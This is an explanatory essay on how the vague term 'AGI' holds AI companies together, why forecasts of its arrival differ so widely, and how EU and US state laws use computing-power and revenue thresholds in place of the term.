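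Laclau also describes how this kind of unity ends. The Chartists, a mass movement for political reform in Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, blamed a corrupt state for a wide range of grievances. Drawing on the historian Gareth Stedman Jones, Laclau argues that the movement fell apart partly because the state began to pass more humane laws on housing, health and education. People could then pursue these demands one at a time, and the state no longer looked like an enemy in everything it did.

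By this reasoning, "AGI" should unite people less once they can pursue the part of it they care about elsewhere. Some departures from OpenAI fit this. Liam Fedus, a senior researcher, left in 2025 and co-founded Periodic Labs, which uses AI to discover new materials, and Sutskever founded a company devoted to safe superintelligence. But investors were offering enormous sums to well-known AI researchers at the time, which would have tempted many to leave anyway.

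### Rituals and passwords

The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought people could unite around a symbol while hardly agreeing on what it meant. In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), he used other people's reports of Aboriginal Australian ceremonies to explain how. When people gather and repeat the same words and movements, they excite one another, and each person feels a force greater than themselves, which Durkheim called "collective effervescence". He believed the force came from the group, but the participants credit it to an emblem, such as the animal that represents their clan. The emblem later reminds them of the feeling, which fades unless they meet again.

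OpenAI's chants and burned effigy resemble the rituals Durkheim described. If his theory applies, the people who took part should be more attached to AGI than those who joined later, and their attachment should weaken if the gatherings stop. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has several times as many now, so most of its staff probably never saw Sutskever lead a chant. The theory may therefore explain the loyalty of a few hundred early employees better than that of its current staff.

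A word can also identify members of a group if outsiders find it hard to use. In the Book of Judges, the Gileadites ask people to say "shibboleth" and recognise their enemies by how they mispronounce it. The slang term "AGI-pilled", which describes someone convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything, can work similarly. Someone who has spent years among AI researchers knows when to say it and how seriously to take it, while an outsider has to ask what it means. If the term had a precise definition, outsiders could memorise it, and using the term correctly would no longer identify insiders.

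A word no longer distinguishes insiders once everyone uses it. By 2026 newspapers were putting "AGI" in headlines, which gave insiders a reason to prefer other words. This may explain Altman's remark that people at OpenAI talk more about a ramp of superintelligence, but they may simply have decided that AGI was no longer ambitious enough.

### Promises that become obligations

People can also stay together because they have made promises that are hard to abandon. *Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) argues that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Researchers say what they hope to achieve, and funders pay for the work. Other people make plans that depend on the result, and competitors decide they can't risk being left out. The researchers then have to deliver what they had only hoped for. One of van Lente's examples is the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

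Van Lente later co-wrote an editorial on this approach, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, with Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006). According to a founding article of the field, quoted by Nerlich (2017), expectations attract allies and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, stress that promises matter especially before a technology has shown its practical value, because investors have to keep paying for it in the meantime.

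OpenAI's history follows this pattern. Its promise of AGI helped attract Microsoft's first investment, which paid for better models. Those models attracted more investors and led rivals to spend heavily too. Once OpenAI had committed to buying huge amounts of computing services, even managers who had lost faith in AGI would have found it hard to change course.

But the promise of AGI mainly attracted people and money, and much more specific promises now guide what OpenAI does. Microsoft expects payment for its computers, and customers expect products that work. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make AGI itself binding through the AGI clause, but they argued about it for years and then gave up. A vague term may therefore be more useful for attracting people than for holding them to commitments.

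### The founders of Anthropic leave

A vague shared goal didn't prevent a split at OpenAI in 2020, even though the company was small and nobody had to decide whether a model was AGI. At the end of that year Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. They launched Anthropic in 2021.

The people who left did not need a definition of AGI to agree with one another or to disagree with OpenAI's leaders. Several had worked on GPT-3 or scaling laws. They thought AI would soon become very powerful, as did many who stayed. They disagreed with the leaders mainly about how to develop it safely and whom to trust with it.

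In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, four years after the split, Amodei denied leaving OpenAI because of Microsoft's investment or because the company was selling its technology. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. This is his own side of the story, but if he was right, the invented company leaves out an important kind of dispute, because people can agree about what AGI is and still disagree about who should build it.

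Later events also count against the idea that the word was essential. By the end of 2024, only three of OpenAI's 11 founders still worked there. All of Anthropic's founders were still at Anthropic in 2025, even though Amodei disliked the term "AGI". This comparison is far from conclusive, because Anthropic is about five years younger and its founders had already worked together and chosen one another. Anthropic also uses other vague terms, such as "safe" and "powerful AI", which might unite people in much the same way.

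### The board crisis of November 2023

When OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, both sides claimed to be defending the company's mission. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees wrote in an open letter that the directors had also told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This interpretation was defensible because the directors owed their duty to humanity, and the company was supposed to be a means of serving it.

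More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they couldn't work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission". They threatened to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They could argue that OpenAI was more likely than its rivals to develop AGI responsibly, and that destroying it would put humanity at greater risk.

Neither side could use the mission to prove it was right, because the mission didn't specify whether a good outcome required OpenAI to survive or Altman to run it. A definition of AGI wouldn't have helped much either, because the board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty. The employees won mainly because OpenAI would have been worth very little without them.

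The mission's vagueness probably helped more with the reconciliation. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, but three days later he signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the board's actions. When Altman returned, nobody had to renounce the mission, because everyone claimed to have been protecting it. Eisenberg would have expected this, though colleagues who needed one another might have made peace even with a precise mission.

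During the crisis, hundreds of employees posted the same sentence online: "OpenAI is nothing without its people". This was the kind of ritual Durkheim described, but the employees were expressing loyalty to their colleagues, and the sentence doesn't mention AGI.

### Pay, shares and loyalty

OpenAI's employees also had a large financial interest in Altman's return. Before the board fired him, they had been preparing to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. If the company had collapsed, their shares might have become almost worthless.

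Microsoft said it would match the pay of anyone who joined, which would have reduced employees' financial loss. But one employee told Business Insider that nobody really wanted to work for Microsoft and that many people had felt pressure to sign the letter. So fewer employees were acting from conviction, whether about AGI or about Altman, than signed the letter.

Meta's recruiting campaign in the summer of 2025 put money in direct competition with OpenAI's mission. Altman told OpenAI's staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Several researchers left for Meta anyway, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the staff that the company was reconsidering their pay. OpenAI's managers evidently didn't think the mission was enough to keep people. But most of its researchers stayed, and some probably turned down more money to do so.

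Suppose 90 of the invented company's 100 employees would stay for their salaries and shares whatever AGI meant, and the other ten are divided between the three ideas in the same proportions as before. If the managers adopt the economic definition, about six of those ten will disagree with it. If one in five of those who disagree resigns, the company should expect to lose about one person rather than 12. In that case, its vague mission would have done very little to hold it together.

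Nobody outside these companies knows which version is closer to the truth. No published survey or ethnography from inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta appears to have measured whether an undefined idea of AGI makes employees more committed. Hao's interviews come closest, but she didn't interview a random sample, and evidence that employees believe in AGI wouldn't show that the term's vagueness unites them.

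A company could study this fairly easily. It could ask employees to write down privately what they would count as AGI, then check whether those who disagree with its leaders are more likely to leave than colleagues with similar pay and shares who agree. It could also show some job applicants a mission with a definition of AGI and others the same mission without one, and compare how many in each group accept an offer. Both studies would be imperfect, but more informative than interviews with chief executives.

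### Is the agreement an illusion?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would see the invented company's harmony as a problem. Its employees assume they agree, so they never discuss which goals are worth pursuing. This "illusion of consensus" is one of six traps in their paper. Another is "generality debt", adapted from "technical debt", programmers' term for work they put off and have to do later. Developers who say a system will be general can postpone deciding what it is for, but the decision may be harder later. They also have to decide what "general" means, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight ways researchers use the idea.

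They recommend replacing AGI with many specific goals. They admit that a better definition might be enough, but they think "intelligence" and "generality" have such strong cultural associations that even careful researchers who use the terms may encourage hype.

This argument is more persuasive for AI research as a whole than for a single company. A field benefits when people pursue different goals, because nobody knows which will prove valuable. A company can't pursue every goal, and even a vague common purpose may help people accept decisions that go against them.

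*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is more about investors and politics than employees. Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived. In what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype", people promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now. Uncertainty about what AGI is, when it will arrive and what it will do keeps people interested. He contrasts vague technologies with narrowly defined ones such as insulin. If insulin had failed to treat diabetes, its promoters could hardly have claimed they had meant it to do something else.

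The contrast with insulin helps explain why investors and researchers can keep pursuing AGI after a disappointment. But the paper is theoretical and draws on statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters, so it provides little evidence about what holds their employees together. It also links AGI to a political programme that rejects democratic regulation. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 request to the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models, though some critics suspected he wanted licences to keep out smaller competitors.

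In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, October 2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven argued that belief in AGI resembles belief in a conspiracy theory because it is flexible enough to survive failed predictions and lets believers feel they have seen a truth others have missed. If AGI doesn't arrive by the expected date, believers can change the date or what they mean by AGI.

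One reply is that many people at these companies are sincere. Leike and Kokotajlo, for example, gave up influential jobs at OpenAI because they took AGI seriously. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AGI is just a sales pitch, but it doesn't answer Heaven, since people who believe in conspiracy theories are usually sincere too.

A better reply is that AI companies keep producing systems that outsiders can test. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came almost a year after Heaven's essay. They are much better evidence of progress than conspiracy theorists usually have. People could therefore have good reasons to expect AGI, even if they can't define it.

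Another reply is that research often goes better without a precise goal. Kenneth Stanley, who later led a team at OpenAI, and Joel Lehman tested a version of this idea in 2011 by evolving programs that steered simulated robots through a maze. When they favoured the programs that got closest to the exit, most runs ended in dead ends and only 3 of 40 solved the maze. When they ignored the exit and favoured programs that did something new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

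A company is much more complicated than a maze, but the experiment supports giving researchers the freedom to explore. It gives less support to making AGI the mission, because Lehman and Stanley succeeded by giving the programs no destination. If anything, their result favours the variety of goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

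## What do forecasts of AGI's arrival measure?

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said that AGI could arrive within two or three years. That spring, the median forecast from a panel of AI experts had been 2050. But the panel was predicting an event that its organisers had defined in detail, while Hassabis used a term that readers could interpret for themselves.

Differing definitions of AGI explain a lot of the spread between forecast dates, but not all of it. In one survey, two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 69 years apart. Forecasters who mean similar events can also disagree by decades because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

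### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Like a drink-driving law, they need a measurement and a threshold. They must also specify who decides and what happens if nobody runs the test.

The best-known AGI forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The easier of its two main AGI questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires one system to pass four tests on a computer. In July 2026 its median forecast was August 2028, which means that users collectively gave a 50 percent chance of success by then. The harder question drops the word "weakly" and also requires a robot. Its median was October 2032, a month later than the date Longterm Wiki recorded in March.

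The panel that chose 2050 had a much more demanding definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead describes the event as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

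The institute asked how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year they would agree if they did. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance and the year 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 80 percent and 2047.

The 2050 date therefore excludes futures in which the panel never agrees. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts put the conditional chance at 75 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065.

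The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, uses more specific terms than AGI. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) discusses an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with one would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although the group wants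 companies and governments to do so.

| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | One system passes four tests on a computer | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, one of them with a robot | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of a panel agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | Expert median 2050, if before 2100 |
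| Lifland and colleagues, AI researcher | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, all expert work | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Not specified | 2028 or 2029 |

Definitions probably account for most of the gap between the two Metaculus dates, because many of the same people answer both questions and the harder one requires a robot. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to master expert work much earlier than the institute's panel does, even though they require it to beat top experts and the institute requires it to beat only the 90th percentile. The institute's conditions about cost and agreement would add some delay, but hardly two decades, so most of this gap must reflect different expectations about progress rather than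 different definitions.

The two groups also had different evidence. The institute finished its survey in May, before OpenAI released Astra. Lifland and colleagues were responding to a November report in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland hadn't changed his definition, so the shift measures a change in his expectations.

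In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a looser definition of AGI: an AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3 percent thought it already existed. The sample is too small to represent the field. Still, someone could consistently believe that this kind of AI already exists and choose 2050 for the institute's event.

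### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the clearest test of how much wording affects forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. The survey asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences in expertise between the groups are unlikely to explain a large gap in their answers.

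The task question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The occupation question was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

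The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents put it 69 years later.

The forecast gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a much smaller gap of ten years. A headline reporting the 10 percent dates would make researchers seem much more consistent than one reporting the 50 percent dates.

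The dates also depend on how the researchers asked for them. In the fixed-probabilities framing, as AI Impacts calls it, respondents name the year when an event will have a given chance, such as 50 percent, of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that the event will be feasible by a given year. Grace and colleagues used both framings for each event, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The 2047 date is the year when the average curve crosses 50 percent.

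Grace and colleagues don't know why people forecast later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several possible explanations. One is that people think of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical. Someone who takes "every task" to mean desk work, but counts plumbing in "every occupation", would reasonably give occupations a later date.

Respondents may also have answered the occupation question as if it were about adoption. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's definition. But adoption would have to be extremely slow to account for 69 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge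 jobs will exist by 2034, and even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later.

The questions before the main one could also have affected the answers. People in the occupation group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of obstacles that the words "every task" did not bring to mind. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who feared a war or a long economic collapse might have given later dates only in the occupation group.

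AI Impacts could test these explanations by giving both groups the same instructions and warm-up questions. If the gap remained, the words "task" and "occupation" would be the likely cause. The experiment shows that changing the description of an event can move its forecast date by decades, but not which part of the description is responsible.

The gap persisted in AI Impacts' next survey, published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the task date moved from 2047 to 2042 and the occupation date was 2098. The two dates were 56 years apart, and the researchers still couldn't fully explain why.

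AI Impacts sent that survey to nearly 20,000 addresses. About 10 percent of recipients replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because they publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts used to build its list. The answers predate both GPT-5 and Astra, so the 2042 estimate is a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

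Even "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) doesn't always refer to the same event. Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the survey's definition covers all tasks, including physical ones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* used the same abbreviation for "human-level machine intelligence", by which it meant AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Its forecasters' median was 2030. That date isn't directly comparable with the survey's, because AI that met the cognitive definition might not be able to do physical work.

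### Why did the easier Metaculus date move later?

Metaculus has precise criteria, but they don't prevent confusion about what its dates mean. Its easier question requires "a single unified software system", in Metaculus (2023), to meet four conditions:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a competition for chatbots
- score at least 90 percent on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to
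- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The Turing test now seems well within reach. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. But the Loebner competition was last held in 2019, so someone has to decide whether a different test is close enough to Loebner's.

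A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The system has to work out that "it" means the trophy. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on one large set of these problems in 2023, nearly meeting this condition three years before Astra.

GPT-4 also did well enough on SAT mathematics, but the question limits how many SAT exams a model's training data can include. Developers train large models on enormous collections of internet text, which probably include more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish the full contents. A model could therefore be far better at mathematics than the question requires and still fail to qualify.

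Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from 1984, was a famous challenge because a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. A program called Go-Explore eventually mastered it, but Go-Explore couldn't hold a conversation or take the SAT. The requirement for a unified system rules out bundling such a program with a chatbot. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a general model might master the game too, but AI companies have little commercial reason to prove it.

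These conditions help explain why the median forecast for the easier question moved 16 months later in less than a year, even though AI models improved greatly. The median was 19 April 2027 on 31 August 2025, 17 October 2027 by the end of October (Anthony, 2020), and August 2028 by July 2026. If the remaining obstacles are the contents of training data and a test that nobody bothers to run, better models won't necessarily bring the date closer.

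Another explanation is that the median forecast moves later as time passes without the event. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25 percent chance that the event would happen by 9 January 2026, 50 percent by 19 April 2027 and 75 percent by 5 June 2030. When 9 January passed without a qualifying system, only the other 75 percent remained. Half of that is 37.5 percent, so the new median is the date when the old forecast reached 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 percent. If the probability was spread evenly between April 2027 and June 2030, that date is in November 2028.

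This is close to the August 2028 median, so users could have moved the date to more than a year later just because the event had not happened yet, without becoming more pessimistic about AI. The calculation can't establish that this happened, because it treats a changing crowd as a single forecaster. But it shows why a later median is weak evidence that progress has slowed.

The October 2032 date for the harder question is partly a forecast about robotics. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. The system must also do well on a broad exam and a set of programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car from instructions. A brilliant scientific AI without good robotics would fail.

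A system might pass all four tests in Metaculus's strong AGI question and still not convince people that it is AGI. For example, its abilities might be fixed, leaving it unable to learn a new job. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 percent chance that a system could meet the criteria without really being AGI, but only seven people had traded, so the number means little.

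### Forecasting narrower events

One remedy is to forecast events that are easier to check than AGI's arrival. METR's "time horizon" is a popular choice. It measures the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of three hours succeeds about four times in five on tasks that take such a person three hours.

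The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel could learn within weeks that progress was ahead of schedule, but its forecast of 2050 may take decades to check.

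Research automation is closer to what many forecasters worry about, because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. In a November report, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to produce the estimate. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate even though its target is narrow.

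Forecasters who choose a narrow target still need a threshold. Lifland and colleagues had used time horizons to predict when their automated coder would arrive, but admitted that it was unclear what horizon such a coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate the extra speed. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, so the extra speed is 0.5, and the extra speed doubles every six months. After 18 months it is 4, and programmers work five times as fast. The forecaster still has to decide whether five times is enough to make human programmers dispensable.

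Revenue is another of their measures, and the easiest to verify, since accountants already count it. It's also a useful check on forecasts based only on benchmarks. In the AI Futures Project's exercise for 2025, participants were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. But revenue has the same weakness as the profit test in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, because it depends on prices and competition as well as on what AI can do.

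The main objection to all these targets is that they leave out what people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to grade the results. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show far shorter horizons on real research tasks. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

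Naam's objection is a good reason to be careful about what a benchmark forecast implies, but it also shows the advantage of narrow targets. He could compare a specific prediction with new data and argue that it was wrong, which he couldn't have done with a prediction that AGI would arrive soon. His own evidence also has a gap, because Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, had not released comparable data.

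Forecasters can address the larger question by predicting several events and how they are linked. Alexander gives one forecast for when AI could do knowledge work and another for how long after that it will be before AI does much of it. Someone who thinks companies will adopt AI quickly can accept the first forecast and disagree with the second.

### Questions to ask about an AGI date

Zvi lists the events that people can mean by AI "timelines", which range from the development of a particular ability to human extinction. Two people who both say "2027" may therefore be predicting very different events.

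A forecast's meaning also depends on who decides that the event has happened, and on whether AI must be able to do the work or must actually be doing it. The date may be a median, an early possibility or a best guess, and it depends on what the forecaster assumed. Lifland and colleagues could be right about the technology and wrong about the year if governments take their advice and slow it down. The age of a forecast also matters. The 2042 date appeared in September 2026 but was based on answers that were already 21 months old.

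Hassabis's estimate shows how much these questions can clarify a vague forecast. He said in April that today's systems lacked continuous learning and had problems with memory and reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He presumably expects AGI to be free of these weaknesses, so Astra's test scores alone wouldn't fulfil his prediction.

The change in his estimates may be more informative than the latest date. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and by October his estimate was two or three years. If he meant the same thing by AGI each time, he now expects much faster progress than he did in December. But he has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so it's unclear how much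 of the change is a forecast rather than a warning.

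## What happens to laws and policies that rely on the term?

A vague law can leave a company unsure whether it is acting legally. Legislators have mostly avoided the term "AGI" in binding AI rules. They regulate models by how much computing power went into training them, and companies by how much money they make. "AGI" and "superintelligence" appear mainly in recommendations, plans and political declarations, where disagreement about their meaning carries no legal penalty.

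### "General-purpose" AI in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", a term that resembles "AGI" but covers far more, including the models behind ordinary chatbots. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition doesn't mention human abilities, so nobody has to decide which humans to compare the model with.

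The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models so far, according to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Officials would find this hard to judge for every new model, so the Act also sets a threshold for training computation. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers).

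A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is over it. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, but nobody can calculate in advance whether a model will match skilled adults at most mental tasks.

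The threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, which the European Commission says only a handful of companies currently develop. But a well-designed model might match them with less computing power. The Commission can therefore apply the rule to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's size and training data. It must also update the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make them outdated. This discretion helps keep the rule relevant, but it means the developer of the model at 9 × 10²⁴ can't be sure of escaping it.

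IAPP notes that the definition also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That could be a serious gap, because the most powerful systems may spend months inside a company before anyone else can use them. OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof to an internal model more capable than Astra.

### Computing power and revenue in three American states

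California's law, SB 53, has a threshold ten times as high. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes operations used to adjust the model later. If the original training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and further training took 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

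Anyone who develops a frontier model in California has to publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, among other duties. The law also defines those risks in numbers. They include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control, for example.

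New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Lawmakers replaced computing power with revenue as the test for a large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

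Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which largely matches the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Revenue is the easiest of these triggers to check because checking it doesn't require access to a model.

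The table applies the triggers to four imaginary models. Each developer has only one model and sells it in Europe.

| Model | Training operations | Developer's annual revenue | EU presumption of systemic risk | Frontier model in California and New York | Duties of a large developer there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient model, as capable as the leader's | 8 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion | No | No | No |
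| Ordinary commercial model | 3 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up's first model | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Industry leader's model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two lawyers with the right figures should fill in this table the same way. But the efficient model meets none of the triggers unless the Commission steps in, even though it is as capable as the industry leader's. The start-up avoids the heaviest state duties because it has nothing to sell yet, which is a poor guide to what its model can do. California's legislators acknowledged this problem, writing that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need more legislation.

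Computing thresholds also become outdated. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, half of California's threshold. And a threshold based on training doesn't account for what happens afterwards. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different harnesses, but its training was the same both times. Officials applying California's law therefore don't have to decide which score counts, but the law doesn't reflect a large difference in what the system can do.

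Revenue and computing power are crude measures, but the states can revise them openly. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI is detailed, but it would do badly on the first test because nobody knows a model's score before training it.

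### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has been much less cautious about the term AGI. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) explains that AGI generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

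These are two different standards. A system that equalled the best doctors, lawyers and mathematicians without beating them would meet only the first. The second is closer to what most people call superintelligence. "Every task" is also extremely strict, because a system would fail if a clever person solved a single puzzle better. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass", which makes it sound as though AGI had to take power from people as well as outperform them.

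Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the project's details to the executive branch, and that the government would have to sign contracts with AI companies, as it had for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. But anyone could see when those projects had succeeded. If the government agreed to pay for AGI, someone would have to decide whether a company had delivered it. Without an agreed test, the government and the company could have a dispute like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, but over public money.

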